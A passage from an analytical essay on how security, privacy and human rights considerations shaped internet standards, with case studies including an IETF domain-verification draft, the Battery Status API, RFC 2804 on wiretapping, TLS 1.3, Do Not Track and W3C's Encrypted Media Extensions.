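The share of RFCs with a security section (the first row) rose from zero to over 90% in the year before Postel published the rule, which makes it harder to credit the rule with that increase. He may have written down an existing habit, or authors may have known that the rule was coming. The sections' length and coverage grew only afterwards, which is better evidence that the rule and the guidelines helped. But security was also becoming a profession in those years, which Rabkin and colleagues give as the reason the sections improved, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

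The last row gives the results of an automated keyword search for ten topics from the 2003 guidelines. Even after those guidelines appeared, the search found little more than one topic in the average section. Some documents have little to do with security, and keywords miss some discussion, so the true coverage is probably higher, but it would have to be several times higher to count as thorough.

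Whitaker and colleagues also trained a classifier to label paragraphs in the rest of each RFC as security discussion or not. It was right for 82% of test paragraphs, but labelling every paragraph "not security" would have been right for about 78%, because most paragraphs are about something else. The classifier missed 44% of the security paragraphs, and 41% of the paragraphs it flagged were not about security. It found a strong upward trend in security discussion over the decades, which is probably real, but the exact amounts are unreliable.

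A security section's word count doesn't show whether the section is correct. RFC 8342, published in 2018, defines an architecture for storing the configuration of network devices. Its security section has 115 words, near the middle of the range, and wrongly states that the architecture has no security impact. Researchers later showed that the architecture makes a denial-of-service attack possible, because RFC 8342 does not specify who should clear out expired rules.

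McFadden and Mills (2020), in *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections*, looked for another sign that specification authors were thinking about current dangers. They counted the words in security sections from 2003 to 2019 and found no significant change in wording after major internet security incidents. Authors may have copied old text, or words such as "attack" and "message" may suit new threats as well as old ones. McFadden and Mills also noticed that some authors may do little more than refer readers to the security section of an earlier RFC. That can be appropriate for a small extension, but one can't tell from a word count whether the author was being lazy.

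In terms of the five steps, these studies measure whether authors wrote about a value, not whether the protocol changed as a result. A longer section may just contain a longer warning. Whitaker and colleagues compared successive drafts and found that in roughly half of them the amount of security text stayed low throughout, while in the rest it grew as the draft neared completion. Text added late may describe decisions the group has already made, or it may cover features that did not exist earlier. Whitaker and colleagues think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to establish whether better sections lead to more secure products.

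### Why the security rule is hard to copy

A section on any other value could be made compulsory too, but somebody would have to check it. Natale, of the research organisation MITRE, argued for a compulsory privacy section on a W3C mailing list in 2013. He said that if the section is optional, writers can leave it out where it matters, whereas those with a harmless specification lose nothing by declaring the impact negligible. Writers of a harmful specification can make the same declaration, as the early security sections show. The IETF has area directors who can hold up a document over security, but none appointed to do so for privacy or human rights.

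Rabkin and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the history of security and advised against compulsory policy reviews, at least in 2010. Companies can take their work to another standards body if a process becomes burdensome. The tools for assessing effects on policy were immature, and too few participants had the expertise to use them.

They illustrate the last point with two American agencies that planned identity documents containing radio chips. The State Department wrote a one-page privacy assessment of its new passports and missed the danger that the passports could broadcast their owners' identities at a distance. It apparently lacked in-house experts and relied too much on assurances from industry. The Department of Homeland Security assessed a similar document and identified threats, remedies and alternative designs.

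By this account, a body that writes AI standards could quickly introduce a compulsory safety section and get little value from it for years. It would do better to first recruit competent reviewers and decide who may send a draft back. The comparison with security is also imperfect. Rabkin and colleagues observe that people in standards bodies widely share the goal of security, while views of privacy differ sharply between cultures and individuals. AI safety includes both kinds of problem. Hardly any working group members will defend an agent protocol that leaks passwords, but they may reasonably disagree about when an agent should stop and ask a human for permission.

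## What happened when individual drafts were reviewed

The IETF's public mailing lists sometimes show whether a reviewer changed a design, which word counts can't. In September 2018 Gurshabad Grover, of the Centre for Internet and Society in India, used the questions in RFC 8280 to review a proposed extension for registering domain names. The emails, meeting minutes and successive drafts are public, so anyone can see what happened to each of his objections.

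### How the verification code works

People usually buy a domain name from a registrar, which passes the order to a registry, the keeper of the list of all names under one ending, such as .com. Registrars send these orders through the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP). Some governments want the buyer or the name checked first. *Verification Code Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (Gould, 2019) proposed a way for the registrar to prove to the registry that this check has taken place. James Gould is an engineer at Verisign, the company that runs .com.

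Suppose a tenants' group wants a domain name for a site that criticises the city's housing office, in a country that requires a check of both the name and the buyer. The extension would work like this:

1. The registrar gives the proposed name and the group's contact details to a "verification service provider", a certified organisation that checks them against local rules.
2. This verifier consults local records that the registry cannot see. Gould's examples are checking that the name is not prohibited and that the buyer is a valid individual, organisation or business in that place.
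3. If the verifier is satisfied, it issues a short code such as "1-abc123", in which the first number identifies the verifier, and signs it digitally.
4. The registrar attaches the signed code to its order.
5. The registry checks the signature. If a required code is missing, the registry can list the name as pending and later as non-compliant.

The code contains no personal data and no reasons for the verifier's decision. If the verifier rejects the tenants, the registry sees only that a code is missing.

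### What the review objected to

Grover's *HR Review* (2018) concluded that the extension would affect freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, and privacy. Several of his objections concerned specific wording or gaps in version 03 of the draft, which required verifiers to store the data they had checked, gave people registering names no control over what verifiers received or kept, and did not say what would happen if a verifier was offline. Verisign's patent application for the mechanism describes a grace period for supplying the codes. Grover inferred that a name could become non-compliant because a verifier did not respond, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the name.

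Most of the other objections were about how a verifier might use its position. It could block names the government disliked. It could compare contact details with other local records to work out someone's religion or ethnicity, and discriminate on that basis. The draft provided no way for the verifier to explain a refusal or for registrants to appeal.

Grover also described how a third person could abuse the system by applying for a prohibited name with someone else's name and address. A verifier with links to the police might then treat the person whose details were used as a suspect. This could happen even with an honest verifier, so it is a better objection than most of those about bad verifiers. However, any system that reports applicants to the police has the same weakness. His argument that the "non-compliant" label conflicts with the presumption of innocence is weaker, because that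 right protects people accused of crimes. Grover acknowledged that some of his concerns came from the consequences of using the extension and not purely from its design, and he suggested that the group describe those consequences in the draft.

Niels ten Oever, who co-wrote RFC 8280, had complained about the lack of privacy considerations much earlier, soon after the working group adopted the draft in October 2016. ARTICLE 19 published its own criticism that December. Gould's change history lists no changes in response. It describes the next two versions only as a "ping update", and the version after those changed a reference and a contact name.

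### From the first reply to the meeting in Bangkok

Gould replied to the review that his draft took no position on how anyone verified registrants, which was a "local matter", and only provided a standard format for what he called common industry practice. He therefore rejected the claim that the extension would affect registrants' rights, but promised to consider the feedback where it raised technical issues.

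Eighteen days after the review, version 04 made storing the personal data optional for verifiers, who had to store only the code and proof of the check. Gould credited Grover for the change.

The working group set aside 15 minutes for the review at its meeting in Bangkok on 6 November 2018. According to the IETF's minutes (2018), co-chair Jim Galvin passed on the area director's view that human rights reviews were individual contributions with no special status. Scott Hollenbeck, another participant, pointed out that the IETF had agreed on documents explaining how to write security considerations, but on none for human rights. Ulrich Visser thought documenting the effects would take little effort and saw no reason to refuse.

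Gould said that he had read RFC 8280, felt unqualified to apply it and did not want his draft to be "a guinea pig". His reluctance is understandable, because the RFC's list of questions is long, but Grover had already answered them and Gould only had to decide whether the answers were right.

The next day Gould told the mailing list that he would add a sentence on the grace period. He did not understand another of Grover's points, that a verifier might alter the data it had checked, and asked for an explanation. He declined to add a human rights section unless the IETF's steering group made such sections part of the standard document structure. Galvin, on behalf of both chairs, then reminded the group that anyone who wanted a section had to propose the text, which the group would treat like any other contribution.

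### Text for two new sections

Four weeks later Grover (2018), in *Privacy and HR considerations for draft-ietf-regext-verificationcode*, proposed two sections. In the privacy section, Grover warned that the extension could expose registrants' personal information in ways they could not control, and that the verifier might combine it with other data. The section's one binding requirement was that anyone offering the extension tell registrants exactly what information the verifier would receive. In the human rights section, Grover warned of censorship, discrimination and the lack of an appeal, and asked implementers to consider these effects before advertising support for the extension.

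Neither section changed any message that the registrar and registry would exchange, partly because of how Gould had divided the system. A field requiring the verifier to explain a refusal would have directly addressed one of Grover's complaints, but the draft did not define the messages between the registrar and the verifier, so it had no obvious place for such a field.

The proposal led to 36 messages from seven people. John Levine, a participant who later had a large influence on the text, urged the group to ignore it as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction". Adam Roach (2018), the area director responsible for the group, replied as an individual that one could call almost any security section tendentious, because the IETF had chosen to be biased towards security. He added that most protocols would work without guidance on security or privacy, so anyone who called Grover's sections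 a distraction would have to call that guidance a distraction too. He asked the group to discuss what the proposal said.

### Does a standard give a government new power?

Andrew Newton, another participant, did discuss it. He first got Gould to confirm that the verifier finishes its check before the registrar sends anything through EPP. Newton concluded that the privacy text did not apply, because the personal data reached the verifier outside the protocol. Ten Oever answered that the two steps could not be separated, since there is no code to send unless someone has handed over the data. Newton replied that the text should then state this, and should also state that the mechanism gave an abusive authority no more leverage than it already had. He argued that an authority that can force a registry to obey verification codes can already force it to remove domain names.

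Ten Oever replied that a standard makes such behaviour easier and more normal, even if something similar already exists. He would have preferred the IETF not to standardise the extension, but thought that if it did, it should at least mention the risks. The two then argued about whether a technical specification is a "norm". Newton said he was not opposed in principle to human rights considerations in IETF documents, but that arguing over such definitions was futile.

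Newton is right that the extension gives governments no new legal power, but their existing power is easier to use when every applicant needs approval first. To remove the tenants' site, an official has to notice it, and its readers may notice when it disappears. If the tenants need a code, the verifier can stop the site before it exists, and no official has to look for critics. A shared format would also make it cheaper for registrars to sell names in several countries with such rules, so the next government to introduce them would probably meet less resistance.

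However, if Gould was right that the practice was common, governments did not need the IETF's help to start it. A signed code also lets a registry confirm that somebody checked a buyer without seeing the buyer's papers, which is better for privacy than sending the papers to everyone. The disagreement depends on whether more governments would demand prior checks if the IETF published a standard for such checks, and neither Newton nor ten Oever offered evidence on that.

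### An argument that backfired

Gould said the exchange with Newton led to two corrections in Grover's proposed text. One concerned its description of the registrar and the registry, and the other concerned a binding policy statement that Gould thought did not belong there. He still thought the warnings about verifiers had nothing to do with his draft.

Grover replied on 28 December by quoting the draft, which described the verifier's role, gave examples of what the verifier might check and required it to store proof of each check. He argued that if the draft could impose duties on verifiers, a considerations section could discuss them. He also showed that the privacy section followed the questions in RFC 6973, which working groups commonly use.

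Grover's argument was good, but it did not have the effect he wanted. The same day, Levine wrote that words such as "must" in a specification are about making systems work together, and that the storage rule had nothing to do with that. He suggested removing the rule or making it non-binding, and Gould deleted it in version 06. The draft no longer told verifiers to keep records, which was a small gain for privacy, but they could still store whatever they liked. Grover had also lost his best evidence that verifiers' conduct was within the draft's scope.

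Roach objected that most binding words in security sections would fail Levine's test as well. Levine answered that security rules stop an attacker from interoperating with a victim, whereas a registry can accept a valid code without knowing the details behind it. In his example, a ministry confirms that it signed a code and says the details are secret. He admitted he would not like such a system but said it would interoperate. His distinction makes sense if a standard exists only to make systems work together, but such a standard does not help a registrant find out why the ministry said no.

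Thomas Corte made the sceptics' case more bluntly, in a message that ten Oever quoted in his reply. Corte thought lawyers and politicians should deal with privacy and discrimination, and engineers should not have to waste time on them. He added that registries often ignore even basic technical requirements in EPP, so nobody determined to abuse the extension would care about a warning. He had a point about governments, but the duty to inform registrants was aimed at companies, some of which would probably have complied.

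### Where the draft ended up

| Objection or proposal | What happened to the text |
|---|---|
| Verifiers must store registrants' data | Gould made storing the data optional in version 04 and deleted the whole storage rule in version 06 |
| The draft does not say what follows when the grace period ends | Gould added in version 05 that the registry's policy decides |
| A verifier might alter the data it has checked | No change |
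| Add a privacy section | Not added |
| Add a human rights section | Not added |
| The extension should perhaps not be a Proposed Standard | Version 06 still aimed for that status |

The second change is a clarification that protects nobody, because a registry may still cancel a name when the verifier fails to answer. Gould also removed a sentence he had added in version 04, which told verifiers to follow privacy law when storing data. Grover agreed to the removal.

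Version 06, dated 10 January 2019, has a security section but none on privacy or human rights. Grover is the first of three people thanked in it. The IETF's March 2019 minutes list the draft as withdrawn by its authors, and it expired that July, according to the IETF's history of the draft. It never became an RFC, and the working group's IETF page still showed it as expired in July 2026.

The IETF never standardised the extension, but it is unclear whether the review was responsible, because the minutes give no reason for the withdrawal. Verisign may have tired of the argument, or it may no longer have needed the standard, having kept the draft active for two years with few changes. Withdrawal also did not stop anyone from using the extension. Version 06 lists two software packages that implemented it, one of them Verisign's own, and describes both as ready for production.

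### A battery reading that could track people

A better-known case from W3C went further, because the reviewers could demonstrate an attack. The Battery Status API let a website ask a browser how full the device's battery was, whether it was charging, and how long it would take to charge fully or run down. A site could use this to switch to a simpler page when the battery was low. The specification described the effect on privacy as minimal, so browsers gave out the information without asking the user.

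In 2015 the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik and his co-authors showed how battery readings could identify a device for a short time. For example, if someone deleted a shop's cookies and returned to its website a few seconds later, both visits might report the same unusual combination of charge and remaining time. The shop could then guess that it was the same visitor and restore the old identifier. Firefox on Linux made this easier because it reported the charge with so many digits that a site could also estimate the battery's capacity, which changes slowly.

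Mozilla first rounded the figure, then in 2017 stopped giving websites access to the feature. The developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, also removed it, while Google kept it in Chrome. Privacy improved for users of the browsers that dropped the feature, even though reviewers had missed the problem before the browsers shipped it. Olejnik and his co-authors showed through their measurements that the claim of minimal impact was wrong, and they did not have to show that anyone intended to misuse the battery level.

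### ICANN's trial assessments

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) makes policy for the domain name system, including rules that registries and registrars must follow. In 2016 it adopted a commitment to respect human rights "as required by applicable law", but the commitment would not take effect until ICANN's board approved an interpretation of it. The board had not done so by October 2019, when *Designing a Human Rights Impact Assessment for ICANN's Policy Development Processes* (Kurre, Bopanna and Ruckstuhl, 2019) described how volunteers had tried to put the commitment into practice anyway.

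The volunteers went through four designs. The first was a sketch. People generally welcomed it, but it did not make clear how the wider ICANN community would take part. The second was a questionnaire, which failed in early trials because a group could not easily fill it in together. The third was a shared spreadsheet of the effects of proposed changes. It could not easily record harm from rules that stayed the same, and nothing in ICANN's process used the results.

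For the fourth, the volunteers added a column for recommendations, so that someone could use a row as a complete argument at a meeting. In one row, they wrote that companies and groups applying to run a new domain ending had no proper way to appeal, and that this would hurt poorer or less experienced applicants most. They proposed a dedicated appeals channel. Assessors were also instructed to rate each impact by its seriousness, the number of people affected and how hard it would be to undo. Kurre and colleagues warned against relying on the scores alone.

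Ten volunteers tested the final design on ICANN's review of its rules for new domain endings. All came from ICANN's non-commercial groups, many were new to making ICANN policy, and none had been active in this review, which had been running for about three years. Kurre and colleagues say the volunteers were less effective because they started late and lacked knowledge. Many of the volunteers' findings came from comments others had already submitted. The trial achieved its main purpose of producing a usable format, but Kurre and colleagues do not report that it changed any policy.

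Badii (2025), in *Implementing Human Rights Checklist in PDPs*, reported on a shorter method, a checklist that ICANN's non-commercial group applied to a review of the rules for moving a domain name between registrars. The review had already finished, so the group could do little except ask the council in charge to act on the reviewers' recommendation to study better ways for people to challenge improper transfers, such as those of stolen names.

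Badii therefore wants reviews to start earlier and require less work. In her slides, she proposes a 30-minute human rights check when a policy group starts and again when it publishes its initial and final reports. Only certain triggers would lead to a fuller assessment of three to five pages. The final report would include a page listing what the group had changed to reduce harm. She leaves open what the council should do if serious risks remain, so the method still lacks an equivalent of the IETF's security area directors.

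### Which objections changed the text

Objections to specific passages had the most effect in the verification case. Gould could reword the storage rule and fill the gap about the grace period without conceding that his extension violated anybody's rights. He changed nothing in response to the broader warnings about censorship and discrimination, although these described more serious harms. Cath and Floridi similarly heard in interviews that values enter protocols when there is a clear technical justification. A reviewer who wants to show results will therefore be tempted to concentrate on small faults.

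The chairs asked for replacement wording and Grover supplied it, but the group argued over it and left it out. Gould, the draft's author, wrote the changes that did go in. A reviewer probably has to offer wording to get a proper hearing, but in this case the author's willingness to make changes mattered more.

Allies helped only if they could change the document or the product. Roach was the most senior person in the discussion, but he spoke as an individual and did not use his position to insist on the sections. Levine, who had wanted to ignore Grover's proposal, got a sentence deleted because Gould agreed with his technical reason. Mozilla could remove the battery feature from Firefox without persuading a working group or waiting for a new version of the standard.

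The evidence on timing is mixed. Ten Oever raised his concerns two years before Grover's review, but they did not change the draft, so starting early was not enough. Reviewers who started late still had fewer options, as ICANN's volunteers found. The battery research came latest, when browsers already had the feature, but it had the largest effect. Browser makers can remove a feature with a software update, and websites could manage without the battery level. A widely used message format would have been much harder to withdraw.

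### Reviews that leave no trace

These cases are not a fair sample. People remember the battery research because it succeeded, and the verification code left a long record because people argued about it in public. A reviewer who emails an author and gets no answer leaves very little record. Successes can also go unrecorded, since an author may fix a problem after a conversation in a corridor and never write down who suggested it. Gould named the person behind most of his later changes, which made them traceable, but authors do not have to do this.

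The HRPC group has a public repository for its members' human rights reviews. Under its instructions, reviewers answer the questions in the guidelines, add the file and share the analysis with the draft's authors. The instructions do not require anyone to record how the authors replied or whether the text changed, so the files alone cannot be used to calculate a success rate. To do that, a researcher would have to compare the drafts before and after each review and read the emails in between, and would still miss the informal reviews. A list of changes like the one Badii proposes for ICANN would make this much easier, if its writers also included the objections they rejected.

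## Disputes that decided what a standard would protect

Few people outside its working group noticed the verification code extension. Five larger disputes, over web tracking, wiretapping, encryption and copy protection, drew in advertisers, banks, police agencies and film studios. They are also old enough that anyone can trace their outcomes in products as well as in the text of the standards.

### Third-party cookies

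A web server normally treats each request as unrelated to earlier ones. A cookie lets the server link requests from the same browser. The server sends the browser a short piece of text, and the browser returns it with each later request to that server. Online shops use cookies to keep track of what is in a customer's basket.

The privacy problem arises because one page can contain material from several servers. Suppose a news site carries an advert from an advertising company's server. The browser fetches the advert, accepts a cookie from the company, known as a third-party cookie, and usually tells the company which page the advert was on. If the reader then opens a health site that uses the same company, the browser returns the same cookie. The company can now record both visits under one number, although the reader never chose to visit its server.

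The IETF participants who began writing a cookie standard in December 1995 were only dimly aware of advertising networks. One of them, Koen Holtman, worked out in theory that a company could use cookies to build profiles of users. He persuaded the others that Europeans would object, since the EU had just adopted a directive requiring consent for such data collection. Most of the advertising networks were founded during this work, and they wanted profiles to target adverts. They did not know that the IETF was writing a standard that affected them.

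Paul Grand spoke up for advertisers during the last call in August 1996, complaining that the draft would hurt web commerce. Harald Alvestrand, then an area director, replied that he could not see advertisers suffering much from being unable to track users. The steering group wanted stricter wording than the working group thought browser makers would accept, and the two groups compromised.

The resulting standard, RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), prohibited browsers from exchanging cookies with a third party that the user had no chance to check beforehand. Browsers could offer a setting that lifted the restriction, so long as it was off by default. Lou Montulli worked at Netscape and had written its original cookie specification.

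Netscape and Microsoft ignored the default anyway. Both gave their browsers away and sold server software to companies that wanted advertising, so obeying the standard would have annoyed their paying customers. The working group kept the default in its 2000 revision despite protests from the advertising networks. A year later, Shah and Kesan found that the latest versions of both browsers still accepted third-party cookies unless the user changed the setting. Hardly anyone did; in 2001 the analytics company WebSideStory found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies across more than a billion page views.

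In 2011 the IETF gave up and left the choice to browser makers. Some of them later went further than the 1997 text had. Apple's Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in 2020, and WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More* called it the first mainstream browser to do so. Google, which unlike Apple depends on adverts on other companies' websites, had announced that Chrome would follow by 2022. But Chavez (2025), in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, wrote that Chrome would keep its existing approach and leave the choice to users. In October 2025 Google said it would retire most of the replacement tools it had been building.

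In *Third Party Cookies Must Be Removed*, W3C's architecture group meanwhile called these cookies harmful to the web (Guy, Appelquist and Beeman, 2024). The IETF's current draft, *Cookies* (Van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), is more cautious. It recommends that browsers restrict third-party cookies as far as compatibility permits, but requires no particular policy, because its editors, one at Apple and the other at Google, think it too early to declare consensus on one. The IETF's text is therefore weaker than it was 29 years ago, even though most browsers now limit third-party cookies in some way.

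### Wiretapping

Telephone companies have long built equipment that lets police listen to a suspect's calls, often because the law requires it. When calls began to move to the internet in the late 1990s, members of an IETF working group on internet telephony asked whether they should add such a feature to their protocol.

The confidentiality of everyone's calls was at stake, not only those of suspects. A wiretap has to copy traffic to a third party without either caller noticing. A phone system that can do this can't guarantee privacy to anyone, because callers can't tell whether somebody has switched the function on.

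Some participants thought governments had no right to wiretap at all. Others expected somebody to standardise wiretapping anyway, and wanted the people who understood the technology to do it. In its call for discussion, the IETF asked whether leaving the work to others would weaken its control over its own standards, and whether it could make wiretaps more secure by designing them itself.

Because the question was new, the IETF's leaders opened it to everyone before letting the working group continue. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list called Raven, and about 50 posted. At a plenary meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke. In the show of hands that followed, many opposed the feature and very few strongly supported it, but a sizeable part of the audience raised their hands to abstain.

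The leadership then wrote the policy, RFC 2804. In it the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when making standards. It gave several reasons:

- Wiretap laws differ between countries, so a standards body that covers a single jurisdiction is better suited to the task.
- Wiretap features make protocols more complex, and complexity almost always harms security, even when nobody is using the wiretap.
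- Police can already intercept much unencrypted traffic with ordinary network functions.
- No engineering solution would let them read traffic that the users themselves had encrypted well.

The policy took no moral position because participants had not agreed on one. It also encouraged anyone who designed a wiretapping mechanism to publish it so that others could look for flaws.

Cisco, which makes network equipment, took up that invitation. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004) described a router that copies a suspect's traffic to a separate device, which converts it to the format the police require. The document appeared as an RFC with a note that it was not a candidate for any level of standard. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy, told network operators in an email (*voip calea interfaces*, Baker, 2006) that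 Cisco had published the design because RFC 2804 asked for openness, and had also submitted it to ETSI.

ETSI was willing to standardize wiretapping. ETSI's *TC LI* describes a committee that writes standards for handing intercepted communications to the authorities, and says that countries around the world are adopting them. According to a flyer from ETSI (2026), the committee brings together police agencies, governments, network operators and equipment makers. This is forum shifting that the IETF endorsed, because RFC 2804 had said that other bodies were more appropriate. The IETF's refusal kept wiretap features out of the internet's core protocols, but moved their design to a committee that includes the agencies that use them.

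Later break-ins support the warning that wiretap systems attract intruders. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) put the number at nine or more US companies and reported that the hackers had reached the systems that handle wiretap requests. The break-ins do not show that the IETF's refusal made anyone safer, because the companies built the systems anyway, and the IETF might have designed better ones.

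### Decrypting recorded traffic

Before TLS can encrypt a connection, the browser and the website must agree on a secret key over a network where others may be listening. The dispute over TLS 1.3 concerned the confidentiality of traffic that someone records now and tries to read later.

Older versions of TLS allowed the browser to choose a secret and encrypt it with the website's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key could recover it. But the website used the same private key for a long time, so anyone who stole it or obtained it through a court order could decrypt every such connection they had recorded.

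TLS 1.3 dropped this method. In a normal new connection, each computer now creates a temporary key, and the two computers combine these keys to produce the shared secret, a procedure called ephemeral Diffie-Hellman. They then delete the temporary keys. The website's long-term key only proves its identity, so someone who steals it later cannot use it to decrypt old recordings. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

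The working group agreed to remove the old method in 2014, around the time the IETF declared mass surveillance an attack. Browser makers and large web companies mostly supported the change. Banks and other data centre operators had reason to oppose it, because TLS 1.3 would break the way they monitored their own networks. They copied encrypted traffic to monitoring equipment that held the private keys and could decrypt it to look for fraud, intruders and faults. They could still keep records on each server, but said this would be expensive and would miss things.

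A trade group for American banks raised the problem on the mailing list in September 2016, more than two years after the decision. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, answered that the work was meant to make the internet more secure and that the banks had joined the discussion very late.

In July 2017 several engineers proposed that a data-centre server keep using one Diffie-Hellman key, instead of making a new one for each connection, and share that key with the monitoring equipment. Opponents pointed out that a government could force a public website to do the same, and that its visitors would probably not notice. The meeting in Prague did not reach consensus. A second proposal required the browser or other connecting program to agree to the monitoring. This meant the monitoring would no longer be secret, but opponents still feared that governments or employers would make agreement compulsory.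 A meeting in London in March 2018 also failed to reach consensus.

The IETF's decision rule helped the defenders of forward secrecy here. The old method was already gone from the draft, so they only had to prevent consensus on an exception. The banks might have had a better chance in 2014, when those who wanted to remove the old method still needed consensus to do so.

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without an exception. Two months later ETSI published a variant for data centres, in which the server reuses its key and shares it with monitoring equipment, much as the first proposal had suggested. ETSI first called the variant eTLS, but renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected that people would mistake it for TLS. The server is supposed to disclose the monitoring in its certificate, the file that proves its identity. An ordinary browser can connect to such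 a server without modification, but it does not look for this notice.

This last detail shows a limit of the IETF's text. A browser can't check whether a server has deleted its temporary key. At most, it could notice that the server had reused a key. An operator who wanted to keep the key therefore didn't need ETSI's permission, although a published standard makes it easier to buy compatible equipment and satisfy an auditor.

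TLS 1.3 spread widely on the public web. The number of operators using the ETSI variant is hard to estimate, because it is meant for private networks and looks much like TLS 1.3 from outside. The sceptics are right that the banks found another forum. But the banks had asked for an exception to the protocol that everyone uses and ended up with a separate specification for their own networks, which makes a considerable difference to someone reading a website at home.

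### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a second attempt to stop the profiling that the cookie standard had tried to prevent. When a user switched on the setting, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request, which meant that the user did not want to be tracked. The browser did not block anything, so the protection depended entirely on whether the companies receiving the requests, which made money from tracking, chose to comply.

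The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed Do Not Track in December 2010, Mozilla added the signal to Firefox in 2011, and W3C set up a working group that year. Privacy advocates wanted companies that received the signal to stop collecting data about the user's visits to other sites. Advertising companies were more willing to stop showing targeted adverts than to stop collecting data. The two sides also disagreed about defaults. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless users turned it off, and advertisers replied that they would disregard such a signal because it expressed Microsoft's preference.

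W3C's working group tried to agree on a definition of tracking. In September 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the American industry's own privacy programme, withdrew. The remaining members produced two documents. One defined the Do Not Track signal and specified that browsers should send it only to express a user's own choice. The other set out what a company should do on receiving it, with exceptions for purposes such as billing and security. Companies that had not promised to follow the second document were free to ignore the signal.

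W3C closed its Do Not Track working group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work, and published the specification of the signal as a note instead of a standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards because it was concerned that trackers could use the signal to help recognise a browser, so a request for privacy might make its sender easier to track. Firefox dropped the setting in 2025.

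In 2020 privacy researchers, publishers and browser makers launched its successor, Global Privacy Control, which is technically almost the same: a single line that the browser adds to each request. The main difference is that California requires companies covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid request not to sell the user's personal information. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. Colorado and several other states have similar requirements.

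W3C's Privacy Working Group has since taken up Global Privacy Control as a draft standard, so the signal gained legal force before formal approval. In October 2025 California also passed a law requiring browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal from January 2027. Chrome and Safari had none built in when the governor signed it. Global Privacy Control is a narrower request than Do Not Track was, because a website may still collect data for its own use. Companies that these laws don't cover may still ignore it.

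### Encrypted video

Film studios require streaming services to make their videos hard to copy. Browsers used to rely on plug-ins for this. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) replaced the plug-ins with a standard interface between a website and a separate decryption module, as ETCentric's *W3C Officially Recommends EME Spec for DRM Protection* explains. Playing a film works roughly like this:

1. The website sends the browser an encrypted video.
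2. The decryption module produces a request for a licence, which the website passes to a licence server.
3. The server returns a key that only the module can use.
4. The module decrypts the video, without showing anyone how.

The dispute was about the freedom to examine that module. It runs on people's computers and, like any other software, may contain security flaws. But the United States and many other countries prohibit breaking copy protection, sometimes even when the person copies nothing illegally, so a researcher who took the module apart to look for flaws could face a lawsuit. EME made software protected by these existing laws a normal part of the browser.

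Netflix and the film studios' trade association wanted EME, according to Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017), which strongly criticized the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had joined W3C, opposed all copy protection on the web but offered a compromise. It would stop opposing EME if W3C extended its intellectual property rules to deter members from using copy-protection laws in connection with the standard (InfoQ, 2017). W3C already had a similar rule, which made members promise not to enforce certain patents against people who implemented its standards. Other members also objected to EME, including the Ethereum Foundation, many of whose developers do security research (Pitts, *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation*, 2017).

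W3C asked its members to review EME in March 2017. In July its director, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, overruled the objections. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* argued that hundreds of millions of people wanted to watch videos online and should be able to do so safely. The EFF appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the proposed promise to the members.

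Member organisations voted on the appeal until mid-September. W3C reported that 108 supported the director's decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. Support was 58.4% of the 185 votes, or about 65% excluding abstentions. The members voted on whether to uphold the decision, so the result does not show how many would have accepted EME with protection for researchers.

W3C published EME as a Recommendation without the promise. Its leadership recommended that companies not use copy-protection law against security research, but no member had to agree. The EFF resigned from W3C. Streaming services were already using EME, and the main browsers had supported it for years, so a vote against it would have withheld W3C's approval but not removed EME from browsers. American researchers doing good-faith security research have had to rely on an exemption from the law, which the authorities reconsider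 every three years.

### Interests, law and other forums

The table compares the cases on three points. Global Privacy Control has its own row because its legal position differs so much from Do Not Track's.

| | Did implementers' interests agree with the value? | Did law back the value? | Did the losers have another forum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies (1997) | No, browser makers' paying customers wanted advertising | EU law pointed that way, but no law required the default | They did not need one, since browser makers ignored the rule |
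| Wiretapping (2000) | Partly, since equipment makers also sold to companies with wiretap duties | No, many laws required wiretaps | Yes, ETSI |
| TLS 1.3 (2018) | Yes for browser makers and large websites, no for many data centres | Not directly | Yes, ETSI |
| Do Not Track (2011–2019) | No, recipients of the signal earned money from tracking | No | Advertisers did not need one; advocates turned to state law |
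| Global Privacy Control (since 2020) | Mostly no | Yes, in California and several other states | Companies can lobby or sue |
| Encrypted Media Extensions (2017) | No, studios and streaming services wanted to keep their legal rights | No, the law created the risk | No other body could bind W3C's members |

Implementers' interests matter most when the companies that must act would lose by doing so. Do Not Track relied on trackers to restrain themselves, and they declined. Forward secrecy needed support only from browsers and websites, whose owners largely wanted it, so the banks could not stop it on the public web. But "implementers" is too broad a category, because Apple and Google chose different defaults for third-party cookies even though both have known for years what those cookies do.

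Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control come closest to a fair test of what law adds. The two signals are nearly the same line in a web request, but Do Not Track failed, while Global Privacy Control led to fines and compliance. The comparison isn't perfect, because Global Privacy Control is a narrower request and arrived when privacy had become a bigger political issue. Still, Sephora would have been very unlikely to pay $1.2 million over Do Not Track. A standards body probably needs legislation to get a reluctant company to honour a signal.

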